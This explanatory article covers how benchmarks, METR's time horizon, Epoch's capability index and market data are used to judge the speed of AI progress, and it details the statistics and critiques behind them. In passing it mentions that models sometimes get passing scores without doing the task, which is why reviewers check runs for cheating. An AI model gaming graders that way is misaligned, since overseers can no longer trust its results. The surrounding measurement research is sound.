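# How different kinds of evidence shape judgements about the speed of AI progress

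## What can "fast AI progress" mean?

AI progress is the improvement of artificial intelligence systems over time. People also use the phrase more loosely for growth in AI spending, the number of users, or AI's effects on the economy and science. Close observers of the field disagree about how fast it is moving. Some of that disagreement is about facts, but much of it comes from people measuring different things and calling them all "AI progress".

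On 5 November 2026, for example, METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that tests AI models, published an estimate that Anthropic was improving its Claude models about twice as fast as before (*Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, 2026). The same day, the Nasdaq Composite, an American share index heavy in technology companies, fell 5.5% (The Straits Times, *Nasdaq posts biggest daily drop in 19 months*). Investors feared that the Democrats' victory in the midterm elections would slow data centre construction, and they already doubted that spending on AI would pay off (The Korea Times, *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day*, 2026).

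Both can be true. METR's estimate concerns what Anthropic's models can do on well-specified tasks, roughly those with a clear goal and a checkable result, while share prices depend on what investors expect companies to earn. If a town refuses a building permit or borrowing becomes more expensive, the firms that house the chips could earn less than shareholders had hoped, even while models improve at double speed.

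### Models, agents and tests

Most of the dispute is about language models, which are programs that learn from very large amounts of text to predict what comes next. Developers then train them further to answer questions, write code and follow instructions. A model is called an agent when it carries out a task over many steps, using tools such as a browser or a computer.

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule for comparing AI systems. Once the best systems get nearly everything right, their scores no longer distinguish them, and the benchmark is called saturated. Researchers then write a harder test, but its scores are not comparable with the old ones. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* gives this as the reason long trend lines are so hard to draw.

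Judgements of speed also depend on whether unreleased models are counted. Frontier models are the most capable models in existence at a given date, and the public may not have access to them. A company normally uses a new model in-house before selling it, so an employee and a customer could reasonably judge the pace of progress differently on the same day. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR's reviewers saw data on three unreleased Anthropic models that had finished training between July and October 2026. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, AI building better AI), the blogger Zvi argued that someone who looks only at public models can still make a case for one sudden jump and an otherwise unchanged pace, but that this case fails once the unreleased models are included.

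### Five things people call progress

Inputs are the computing power ("compute"), data, researchers' labour and money that go into making AI. Capability is what a system can do when someone tests it, whether or not anyone uses it for that. Adoption covers the share of people or firms that use AI, how often they use it and what they use it for. Revenue is what customers pay. Effects are changes in the economy or in science, such as more output per worker, lost or changed jobs, or new discoveries.

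These can form a chain: money buys chips, the chips are used to train better models, better models attract users, the users pay, and their work changes. Something like this probably has to happen eventually for the money to keep coming, but over a year or two any step can be delayed or fail to happen.

"Fast AI progress" can mean rapid growth in inputs or in capability. More computing power usually gives a better model, and AI spending is approaching $1 trillion, according to Slashdot's *US Tech Stocks See Sharp Falls As AI Spending Nears $1 Trillion* (2026). But METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the speed-up at Anthropic, KSL reported. Better methods can get more out of the same chips. Inputs can also change in ways that matter to shareholders but don't affect existing models. For example, UBS analysts estimated that pauses in construction could put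 at risk about 30% of the data-centre capacity that America expects to add in 2028, The Korea Times noted.

Capability and adoption can also grow at different rates. By 2018, language models were beating people on a reading comprehension test but, as Second Thoughts pointed out, were still useless for most tasks. A test score also hides differences between kinds of task. When METR updated its measurements in November 2026, it found continued rapid gains on some capabilities and weaker results on tasks that called for judgement, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Adoption can rise even when the technology doesn't improve, because people hear about a tool and learn how to use it. In a study of coding sessions up to April 2026, Anthropic reported that the share of projects on the code-sharing site GitHub with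 coding-agent activity had more than doubled since late 2025. Presumably some of that increase came from better agents and some from habit, but the figure alone doesn't show how much came from each.

Revenue does not simply follow the number of users. Someone on a free plan counts towards adoption but pays nothing, while a few large business customers can raise revenue with hardly any change in the user count. Growth at one company can also look like growth in the whole field. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, found that revenue at the leading AI companies seemed to be speeding up because of Anthropic, and warned that Anthropic's growth might fall back to the field's average now that it had caught up with OpenAI, its main rival. Share prices do not always follow revenue either. The chipmaker AMD reported that its data-centre sales had more than doubled, but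 its shares still fell by a double-digit percentage on 5 November, according to IBTimes UK's *Nvidia Stock Tumbles Alongside Qualcomm* (2026).

Effects are the hardest of the five to infer from the others, since people can use a tool, and pay for it, before they know whether it helps. In a trial with open-source programmers, METR (2026) found that the AI tools of early 2025 made tasks take 19% longer. Later data suggested a speed-up, though the margins of error still included no speed-up. The programmers' use of AI therefore counted as progress in adoption from the start, even though their work speed was at first evidence against progress. A large effect could also come with almost no adoption, for example if a system used by only a handful of mathematicians settled an old problem.

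The boundary between one stage and the next depends partly on who is defining the stages. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) divides AI research into inputs, process and outputs, and counts improvements in what models can do as outputs. For an economist, a better model is closer to an input. OpenAI also lists coding agents among the inputs to its own research, so the output of one round of progress becomes an input to the next.

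### Level, rate and acceleration

Each of the five has a level, a rate and possibly an acceleration. The level is how much there is at a given moment, the rate is how quickly the level changes, and acceleration is a rise in the rate. Progress that is fast but steady has no acceleration. A level can also remain high after a sharp fall. For example, the Nasdaq was still up 4.6% for the year after its worst day in 19 months, according to The Straits Times' figures.

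The most quoted example in AI is METR's time horizon, the length of task, measured by how long it takes skilled humans, that a model completes at a stated success rate, here 50%. METR (2026) put Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon at 320 minutes in a January 2026 revision of its estimates, which is a level. The best models' time horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, which is a rate. Whether the doubling time has since shortened is a question about acceleration.

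Arguments about AI progress often confuse how capable AI is with how fast it is improving. "AI still can't do my job" is about current capability, so it doesn't rebut the claim that AI is improving quickly. Whether a system is poor or excellent, it can be improving quickly or hardly at all.

Doubling times are awkward to compare, so it helps to turn them into growth per year. If something doubles every *d* months, a year holds 12/*d* doublings, and each one multiplies the total by two:

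yearly factor = 2^(12/*d*)

The number of doublings in a year is 12 divided by the doubling time in months, or 365 divided by the doubling time in days. A quantity that doubles every seven months doubles about 1.7 times a year, so it grows by a factor of about 3.3. If it doubles every four months, it doubles three times a year and grows by a factor of 2 × 2 × 2 = 8. The table applies this calculation to the trends in METR's January revision.

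| Models in the trend | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 to 2025 | 196 days | about 3.6 times |
| 2023 onwards | 131 days | about 6.9 times |
| 2024 onwards | 89 days | about 17 times |

(The top row shows 3.6 rather than 3.3 because 196 days, which METR describes as seven months, is nearer six and a half.) The trends that start later are based on fewer models, so they are less certain. Still, the spread is striking, given that all three rows describe the same measure in the same publication and differ only in where the line starts.

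For something that grows by doubling, "twice as fast" can mean that the doubling time halves. By the formula, this squares the yearly growth factor. Going from a doubling time of seven months to three and a half raises growth from 3.3 times a year to nearly 11 times, rather than 6.6. A post on the forum LessWrong, *METR time horizons now 10x year*, rounds this to 10 and calls it twice as fast "in log space", meaning that the same number of doublings takes half the time. METR's finding about Anthropic also compares the time taken to make the same progress. The company made as much progress on benchmarks in the latest year as in the two years from October 2023 to October 2025, according to the passage of METR's report quoted in NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*. This does not imply that the models became twice as good. Coast FM's *AI is developing so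 fast it is becoming hard to measure* (2026) described the METR trend as AI "getting twice as good" roughly every seven months, but only the length of the tasks doubled. There may be no answer to whether a model that can handle two-hour tasks is twice as good as one that can handle one-hour tasks.

Charts of AI progress usually have a logarithmic vertical axis. On an ordinary axis, each step up adds the same amount. On a logarithmic axis each step up multiplies by the same amount, so that 1, 2, 4 and 8 hours sit at equal distances. Something that doubles every seven months therefore climbs one equal step every seven months, and the result is a straight line. In symbols, if the quantity starts at *N*₀ and after *t* months has reached *N* = *N*₀ × 2^(*t*/*d*), then

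log₂ *N* = log₂ *N*₀ + *t*/*d*

which is the equation of a straight line with slope 1/*d*. A straight line on such a chart therefore means exponential growth with a constant doubling time. A steeper line means a shorter doubling time, and only an upward bend means acceleration.

On an ordinary axis, the same numbers curve upwards, with gains of 1, then 2, then 4 hours in successive periods. Progress therefore appears to be speeding up on that chart but steady on the logarithmic one. Researchers who ask whether AI has accelerated generally mean whether the line on the logarithmic chart has become steeper. In *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, fitted several curves to four measures of capability, including a straight line and one that keeps getting steeper. It then checked how well each curve predicted data that had not been used to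 fit it, and found strong evidence of acceleration in three of the four measures.

A small error in the rate of progress makes a large error in a forecast. Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of 320 minutes, a little over five hours. A year later, that would become about 17 hours if it doubled every seven months, or about 43 hours if it doubled every four. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, faced this choice when she forecast the best time horizon at the end of 2026. She explained in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* that she stayed fairly close to the long-run trend, with a middle estimate of 24 hours. Claude Opus 4.6 came out two and a half months after Opus 4.5 and scored about 12 hours, half of her figure for the end of the year. Cotra did not take that score literally, since METR had few very long tasks to test with, but she concluded that she had guessed too low.

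### Who asks, and for what decision

Investors have to decide what a share is worth and whether to lend money for another data centre, so they care about how much revenue AI will bring in and when. Academics choose what to study and teach, and need to know whether a result about last year's model still holds. Journalists must decide how much weight to give a new result and how to word it. AI researchers want to know when models will be able to do much of the research themselves, partly because that date limits how long they have to make safety methods work. Governments must decide what to require of AI companies and how soon. These groups also tend to trust different evidence. In *The Frontier Is Much More Jagged Than You Think*, Hanania says that people who regard AI as a normal technology, himself included, prefer market indicators, while people who expect it to transform or destroy the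 world listen to those who work in the industry.

Governments are probably in the worst position to see the rate of progress directly. In a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that the pace of AI progress determines how quickly the risks grow, and that outsiders struggle to judge it because most of the research happens inside the companies. OpenAI has argued that the law should require AI developers to track and publish signs that AI is speeding up their research. Some decisions already depend on speed. For example, Anthropic's safety policy includes an early-warning threshold tied to the rate of progress. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR judged it plausible that the company's models had crossed that threshold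 by mid-July 2026.

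## How are benchmark scores turned into a speed?

Most benchmarks produce a percentage, the share of tasks an AI system gets right. Percentages are a poor measure of speed. Take, for example, FrontierMath, Epoch AI's set of hard mathematics problems, which come in tiers of rising difficulty. When Epoch launched Tier 4, the hardest, in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of the problems. QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version in September 2026, and Epoch declared the tier saturated.

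The gain is between six and seven percentage points a month. No later model can maintain that rate, because only 2.4 points are left.

The score could also easily have misled people while it was rising. Suppose AI's mathematical ability had risen at a steady rate over those 14 months. Under a standard statistical model of test scores (the one behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, explained below), readings every three and a half months would have been about 5%, 22%, 59%, 89% and 98%. Someone watching only the percentages would have seen a slow start, then a leap, then a slowdown. Another equal gain in ability would bring the score to 99.5%, which nobody could reliably tell apart from 98% on a test with a few dozen problems.

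To measure speed, researchers need a scale that has no ceiling and on which equal steps mean roughly equal progress. METR uses the time people take to complete tasks, while Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into an abstract score.

### METR's time horizon

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced the time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, and METR describes its more recent practice in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. The method starts with people. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt each task as quickly as they can. It takes the geometric mean of the successful times and treats that as the length of the task. (The geometric mean of two numbers is the square root of their product. If one person needs one hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours long, where an ordinary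 average would make it two and a half.)

A typical task gets about four human attempts, according to Nguyen and Fithian (2026), two Berkeley statisticians who reanalysed METR's data in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*. For 29% of the tasks, METR had no usable human times and relied on an expert's estimate. The people who attempt the tasks also lack prior knowledge of the project, like a new hire or a freelancer, so METR thinks its task lengths probably overstate how long the work would take someone who already knew it.

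Next, METR gives the same tasks to an AI model, along with the tools it needs, and runs each task six times. Software scores the results, and reviewers check suspicious runs for cheating, since a model sometimes gets a passing score without doing the task. This gives METR a list of successes and failures, each with its task length.

Models generally do worse on longer tasks. METR describes the decline with a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that falls from near 100% on very short tasks to near 0% on very long ones. If *p* is the chance of success on a task that takes people *t* minutes, then

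ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = α − β log₂ *t*

The left-hand side is the logarithm of the odds. A success rate of 80% means odds of 4 to 1, and a rate of 50% means even odds, whose logarithm is zero. An algorithm picks the α and β that best match the model's successes and failures. β describes how quickly the model's chances drop as tasks get longer, and α sets where the drop happens. The 50% time horizon, *h*, is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. The left-hand side is zero there, so α = β log₂ *h*, and the equation becomes

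ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = β log₂(*h* / *t*)

For a given model, the odds therefore depend only on how many doublings separate the task from the time horizon.

METR's first estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 was 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% and just 27 minutes at 80%, as reported in The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. (The 320 minutes in the previous section comes from METR's revision a month later.) 4 hours 49 minutes is 289 minutes, which is 10.7 times as long as 27 minutes, or 3.42 doublings. Over those doublings the logarithm of the odds falls from ln 4, or 1.386, to zero. So

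β = 1.386 / 3.42 ≈ 0.405

and each doubling of task length multiplies the odds by e^(−0.405), or about two-thirds. On tasks of nearly ten hours, Opus 4.5 would have odds of 2 to 3, which is a 40% chance.

A 95% chance means odds of 19 to 1. The natural logarithm of 19 is 2.944, and dividing that by 0.405 gives about 7.3 doublings. Halving 289 minutes 7.3 times leaves about two minutes.

| Success rate | Odds | Doublings below 4 h 49 min | Task length |
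|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 to 1 | 0 | 4 h 49 min |
| 80% | 4 to 1 | 3.4 | 27 min |
| 95% | 19 to 1 | 7.3 | about 2 min |
| 99% | 99 to 1 | 11.3 | about 7 seconds |

So the same test results give Opus 4.5 a time horizon of five hours or two minutes, depending on the success rate required. The bottom two rows are extrapolations, though. METR doesn't publish a 99% time horizon because measuring one would require many more very short tasks, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result.

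The required success rate affects the estimated speed of progress less than the estimated level of capability, since METR finds very similar trends at 50% and 80%. The two rates can still give different results for a single release. The Decoder noted that Opus 4.5 set a record at 50%, but its 80% figure was about the same as that of older models.

A time horizon is based on how long tasks take people, though people often misread it as the time a model can work on its own. Agents usually finish the tasks they get right several times faster than people do. Success also varies between tasks of similar length, so a two-hour time horizon doesn't mean an even chance on every two-hour task. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third and had mixed results on the rest.

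METR calculates the speed in the last step. It plots the time horizons of record-setting models on a logarithmic axis against their release dates, fits a straight line and reads off the doubling time. Nguyen and Fithian stress that METR uses release dates only in this step, so nothing earlier in the method forces the points into a line. They don't dispute that the growth is exponential.

Errors in the human times affect the slope less than they affect the time horizons themselves. If every task took people twice as long as METR estimates, every time horizon would double, and the line would move up without getting steeper. A pseudonymous blogger, ErnestScribbler (2026), tested this in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* by carrying the uncertainty in the human times through METR's calculations. A systematic error as large as the usual spread between people moved the time horizons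 by a factor of 2.3, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation.

An error that grows with task length would be more serious. ErnestScribbler couldn't test whether more skilled people had worked on METR's harder tasks. If they had, the recorded times for those tasks would be too short, and METR would be underestimating the speed of progress.

Multiplying the human time for a task by the same factor may not always add the same difficulty for AI. METR assumes that difficulty rises in a straight line with task length, while Nguyen and Fithian estimated the shape of the relationship from the data. They found that difficulty is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes but close to METR's assumption elsewhere. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute time horizon is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold jumps and look identical on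 METR's chart.

Models crossed the flat stretch fairly recently. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that GPT-4 had a time horizon of about 4 minutes in March 2023 and that OpenAI's o1 reached 40 minutes in December 2024. Part of that climb was probably easier than it looked, so the early part of a trend line that starts in 2023 may exaggerate progress. By the same reasoning, the later climb from 40 minutes to several hours is more impressive.

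### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The time horizon requires a human time for every task, and METR's tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* (ECI) needs no human times and combines many benchmarks into one scale. It uses item response theory, a branch of statistics best known from educational testing. In the version that Epoch AI wrote out in its acceleration study, the chance that a model answers a question correctly is

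σ(*a*(θ − *b*)), where σ(*x*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*x*))

The function σ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The model's ability is θ and the question's difficulty is *b*, measured in the same units. When they are equal, the model has a 50% chance of answering correctly. The question's discrimination, *a*, is how sharply it separates weaker models from stronger ones. A model whose ability is one unit above the difficulty succeeds 73% of the time if *a* is 1, 95% if *a* is 3, and only 57% if *a* is 0.3, so a right answer on that last question is weak evidence of ability.

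An algorithm adjusts the abilities, difficulties and discriminations together until the predicted results match the real ones as closely as possible. A question that only the strongest models solve ends up with a high difficulty. Models that never took the same test can still be placed on one scale, as long as other models connect them through shared tests. If a 2023 model took only an easy test and a 2026 model only a hard one, the scores of a 2025 model that took both show how much harder the second test is.

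The results determine abilities and difficulties only relative to one another. Adding 10 to every θ and *b* would leave each prediction unchanged, as would doubling them all and halving every *a*. Epoch therefore has to choose two reference points to fix the scale, much as the freezing and boiling points of water fix the Celsius scale. It sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Other reference points would give a different percentage gap, so these scores don't mean that GPT-5 is "15% more capable" than Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

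Equal steps do have a meaning on this scale. The formula is the same as

ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *a*(θ − *b*)

so raising θ by a fixed amount multiplies the odds by a fixed factor, on easy and hard questions alike, provided that they have the same discrimination. A straight line on a chart of the ECI therefore means that the odds of success grow by a constant factor each year. The steady path for FrontierMath near the start of this section comes from this equation: it goes from 5% to 97.6% in four equal steps of θ.

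METR's equation has the same form, with log₂ *h* in place of ability and log₂ *t* in place of difficulty. METR sets a task's difficulty in advance, based on how long the task takes humans, whereas Epoch calculates difficulty from the models' results. Nguyen and Fithian note that Epoch's method lets it combine many benchmarks but makes its index harder to interpret. Most people have some idea of what five hours' work is, but a score of 150 on Epoch's index is meaningful only in comparison with other models' scores.

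METR's estimate for Anthropic, covered in the previous section, used the company's own version of the ECI and came out at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, The Indian Express reported. (A 95% confidence interval is a range that a method produces in such a way that it should contain the true value 95% of the time.)

### Has the line become steeper?

Both scales can show acceleration, but it is harder to tell whether a trend has changed speed than to fit a straight line to it. A flexible curve will nearly always fit past data better than a straight line because it can follow random variation. That is why Epoch AI, in the April 2026 study described in the previous section, judged curves by how well they predicted later data. It tested predictions for the next six months, then added one more observation and repeated the test.

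The study covered the ECI, the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon, an index Epoch built from several mathematics benchmarks, and another it built from a coding benchmark called WeirdML. Epoch fitted eight types of curve to each, ranging from a straight line to a hyperbola, which reaches infinity at a finite date.

On the first three measures, two straight lines gave the best predictions, one for reasoning models and one for all others. Reasoning models work through a problem in writing before they answer, and OpenAI released the first, o1-preview, in September 2024. The line for reasoning models started higher and rose roughly two to three times as fast. Epoch is cautious about the cause because several things changed within a few months. Companies let models do more computation per answer and relied more on reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results.

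Several other accelerating curves fit individual measures almost as well as the pair of lines, so the study does not establish a growth rate. The choice of curve matters a great deal for forecasts. If the pair of lines is right, progress sped up once, around the end of 2024, and has been fast but steady since, whereas a curve that keeps bending upwards would mean that progress is still getting faster. The data up to April 2026 fit both patterns reasonably well.

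WeirdML showed no acceleration, and a single straight line predicted it best. This benchmark gives models five attempts to submit working code, without outside tools, and Epoch suggests that recent reinforcement learning hasn't focused on such conditions. If so, the speed-up may be mainly in the kinds of work that companies train for. Epoch points out that its other three measures rely heavily on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. However, the WeirdML result is weaker than the others because it includes only about a year of data from before reasoning models. Whether the gains extend to ordinary work is a separate question. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, calculated that time horizons extrapolated from the ECI were more than 30 times as long as those that OpenAI and Google had measured on their own work.

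None of Epoch's eight curves was an S-curve, which rises exponentially at first and then levels off. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, argued that METR's data support such a curve at least as well as an exponential. They took 15 record-setting models, the latest from November 2025, and fitted

*h* = γ σ(δ₁*d* + δ₂)

where *d* is the release date and γ is the ceiling that the time horizon would eventually approach. The best fit had its inflection point, where growth is at its fastest, on 6 June 2025. The slowdown had therefore already begun, on this reading.

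They also offered a reason for it. Their second model treats a system's overall capability as the product of its basic ability and a boost from reasoning, which both follow S-curves. Growth in such a model can look exponential for years because each new technique takes off as the previous one levels off. Ge and colleagues estimated that basic ability passed its inflection point in November 2024 and that reasoning would do so in June 2026. Without another breakthrough of the same size, progress would then flatten. Their projection stays close to METR's exponential until about July 2026.

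Ge and colleagues' single S-curve fits far better than METR's exponential by their measure of error, with an average squared error of 27 against 340. But this comparison favours the S-curve, which they fitted to minimise errors in minutes, while METR fitted its line to minimise errors on the logarithmic scale. An error of 20 minutes is modest for a model with a two-hour time horizon but enormous for GPT-4, whose horizon is around four minutes, yet squared error in minutes counts both equally. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison isn't fair and that they tested their curves on the same data they had used to fit them, a problem that Epoch's method avoids.

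METR doesn't appear to have replied to the paper directly, but it answers the general objection on its method page. The left half of an S-curve looks like an exponential, so until a slowdown appears, tiny changes in the data can move the estimated ceiling almost anywhere.

Later results count against the single S-curve. An S-curve is at half its ceiling at its inflection point. METR's estimates at the time put the best models of spring and summer 2025 at around 100 minutes (94 for OpenAI's o3, 109 for xAI's Grok 4), so the ceiling should be about three and a half hours. Eleven days after the preprint's date of 9 February 2026, METR added Claude Opus 4.6, whose time horizon it now puts at about 12 hours. Even the bottom of the confidence interval, five hours, is above that ceiling.

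The two-part model is harder to dismiss. It matched METR's exponential until mid-2026, and it predicts a plateau only if there is no new breakthrough. But in November 2026 METR found that some capabilities were still improving exponentially, according to Newsroom America. Anyone who still defends the plateau prediction has to identify the new breakthrough or explain why those measurements are wrong.

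### What happens when the tasks run out

The result for Opus 4.6 also shows how saturation affects a time horizon. To find the task length at which a model's success rate falls to 50%, METR needs tasks both shorter and longer than that length, including many that the model fails. Opus 4.6 solved some of METR's hardest tasks, so the data set a lower limit on its ability but barely constrained the upper limit. Lee reported that METR's confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours. David Rein of METR urged people to take warnings about measurement noise literally.

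An interval from 5 to 66 hours covers a factor of 13, or 3.7 doublings. At the rate METR had found for models since 2023, one doubling every 131 days, that is 16 months of progress. On this measurement alone, Opus 4.6 could be well ahead of the trend or somewhat behind it. The long-run slope is less affected because it is based on many models over several years. But any judgement about recent acceleration depends on the last few points, which METR can measure least well. One of the method's main authors had already complained about false precision in a note METR (2026) published that January.

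Small statistical choices also matter more when a model rarely fails. Fitting the curve involves regularisation, a penalty that discourages extreme values. METR (2026) reports that when it corrected a mistake in this penalty in March 2026, the 50% time horizons of recent models fell by up to 20%, while those of earlier models changed less. This is presumably because the penalty affects the fit more when the data constrain it less.

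METR's main remedy has been to add tasks. Time Horizon 1.1, the January 2026 revision, increased the total from 170 to 228 and the number of tasks lasting eight hours or more from 14 to 31. METR reported that this lowered the upper end of Opus 4.5's interval from 4.4 times the central estimate to 2.3 times. But METR had measured human times for only five of the 31 long tasks and estimated the rest. A 12-hour time horizon therefore depends heavily on estimates of how long the work would take a person. If those estimates were too high only for the longest tasks, the trend line would be too steep.

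New tasks can also change the measured speed. For models since 2023, the doubling time was 165 days on the old tasks and 131 on the new ones. This raised the estimated yearly growth from about 4.6 times to 6.9 times without any change in the technology. The trend line became steeper because the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while the estimate for the later GPT-5 rose by 55%. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty. It considers them an improvement overall, but it had no fixed rule for choosing them.

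The bigger task set soon reached the limit of what it could measure reliably. When METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos to its time-horizon page in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. By August the page still had no time horizons for Claude Opus 4.7 or GPT-5.5. METR doesn't promise to test every release, so the gaps don't prove that it couldn't measure these models, but they make it harder to tell whether the trend line was still rising at the same rate.

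On 20 November 2026 METR published a broader update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). It added more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original set. In one, models had to design new tests for AI. METR's researchers graded these tests and considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who studies AI evaluation, welcomed the more creative tests and said the results didn't surprise him. Open-ended tasks are unlikely to saturate soon, but they need human judges, which makes them slower to score and gives researchers more to disagree about.

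The ECI is somewhat less affected by saturation, because Epoch can add a harder benchmark and link it to the old ones through models tested on both. But it still needs tests that the best models fail. With a discrimination of 1, a model five units above a question's difficulty succeeds 99.3% of the time, and a model eight units above it succeeds 99.97% of the time. This large difference in ability adds only one right answer in about 160. Now that Tier 4 of FrontierMath is saturated, estimates for the strongest models have to come from whatever harder tests remain.

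### How much independent evidence is there?

Costa (2026) set out to forecast AI milestones from public data, but concluded that the data weren't good enough and audited them instead. His audit, *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, uses evidence up to 12 August 2026 on 62 models he selected. The sample isn't a full list of releases, so his percentages describe the evidence he collected rather than the whole field.

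Only seven of the 62 models had both a METR time horizon and an estimate of the computing power used to train them. All 35 open-weight models, which anyone can download, had a compute estimate but no time horizon. Of the 27 closed models, 19 had no compute estimate, including every closed model in the sample from 2026. A trend line over release dates can show how fast the time horizon is growing, but not how much of the growth came from extra computing power and how much from better methods. A forecaster who wants to know what would happen if companies ran short of chips needs a chart of time horizon against compute, which would have only seven points, none of them from 2026.

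Costa's record held 71 quantitative findings, most of them benchmark results. He counted 52 of the 71 (73%) as coming from METR's Time Horizon 1.1. By a standard measure of concentration, the evidence was less varied than if two sources had contributed equally. Fifty-two points close to a straight line are weaker confirmation of the trend than they appear, because they share the same tasks, human times and scoring, and a fault in any of these could affect many of the points at once. Epoch's study has a related weakness, because one of its three accelerating measures is METR's time horizon.

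In his last test, Costa took the seven models in his sample with time horizons from both of METR's versions and plotted the new values against the old ones on logarithmic scales. If the new tasks had changed every time horizon by the same factor, the slope would have been 1. He got 1.206, so one doubling on the old version corresponds to about 1.2 doublings on the new one. Dividing the old doubling time of 165 days by 1.206 gives 137 days, close to the 131 that METR found. The change of tasks alone can therefore account for most of the apparent speed-up between the versions.

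This makes it risky to join the two versions into one line, with old values for early models and new values for later ones, because the line would tend to get steeper at the join even if progress had been steady. METR did join them for its 2019 to 2025 trend, since it hadn't retested the oldest models. The doubling time stayed at 196 days, although METR noted that the points fitted a straight line slightly less well.

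Other benchmarks have the same difficulty, and the answer for them can depend on the choice of axis. Costa compared six models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and on its harder successor, MMLU-Pro. He found a slope of 1.31 using plain percentages, but when he used the logarithm of the odds, as in the ECI's formula, the slope was 0.98, which means almost no stretching.

The comparison includes only seven models, and the 95% confidence interval for METR's slope runs from 1.02 to 1.39. The true distortion could therefore be negligible or almost twice as large as estimated. Costa calculated that reliably detecting a 10% distortion at the current level of measurement noise would take about 31 models with results on both versions. METR had retested only 14 when it released Time Horizon 1.1.

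## Do benchmark gains carry over to real work?

Even a perfectly measured time horizon would describe only METR's tasks, and benchmark tasks are easier than jobs in several ways. Most come with all the necessary instructions and files, whereas an employee often has to work out what a client wants or why a colleague built something a certain way. A single mistake rarely ruins an attempt, and usually nobody else changes the files while the model is working. Most tasks also have results that software can check. AI companies train their models on similar tasks because the same kind of check can supply rewards for reinforcement learning, so models may improve fastest on the kind of work that benchmarks contain.

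Benchmarks could exaggerate how capable AI is, how quickly it is improving, or both. If models always did half as well on real work as on benchmarks, the benchmarks would exaggerate capability but not the rate of improvement. They would exaggerate the rate only if that fraction fell over time.

### Critics of the METR chart

Nathan Witkin argued in *Against the METR graph* that nobody can draw meaningful conclusions from METR's time horizons. METR had not commented when the article came out, but Thomas Kwa, one of the method's main authors, addressed many of the same criticisms in a January 2026 note on the METR website.

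Witkin's first complaint is that the tasks are unrealistic. In its original paper, METR rated most of them for "messiness", using 16 features meant to capture how real work differs from test tasks. No model at the time succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half, and Witkin thinks this should have been the main result. Kwa accepts that the tasks are cleaner than real work. But METR also found that models were improving at similar rates on messier and cleaner tasks, so messiness seemed to affect how well models performed more than how fast they improved. This is only modest evidence that the trend carries over to real work, because even the messier tasks were clean enough for software to score.

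Models may also have memorised some answers, since about a third of the tasks in HCAST, which supplied most of METR's longer tasks, have public solutions. Kwa's note doesn't discuss leaked solutions, but it concedes more broadly that to write gradable tasks that don't overstate real-world ability, METR would have to build more realistic training tasks than the AI companies do, which is hard. *How to game the METR plot* points out that the first version had just 14 tasks lasting one to four hours, the range in which the best models progressed during 2025, so a company could have moved its result by training on a few subjects.

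Witkin's harshest criticism is of how METR measured the time humans take on tasks. METR recruited many of its testers through its staff's professional networks and paid them by the hour, so slow work earned more. It offered a bonus for speed, but only to the fastest person on each task. On problems from METR's own code, its engineers were 5 to 18 times as fast as the outside testers.

Some errors have the opposite effect. METR leaves out failed attempts, and Kwa says counting them would make the task time estimates longer. *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* adds that testers could drop tasks that were going badly and mostly had to stop after eight hours, so the recorded times for hard tasks are probably too short. The contributor trusts METR's estimates for unfinished tasks even less. In the contributor's case, METR relied mainly on the hours a playtester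 reported, and the contributor and playtester both earned more if that number was higher.

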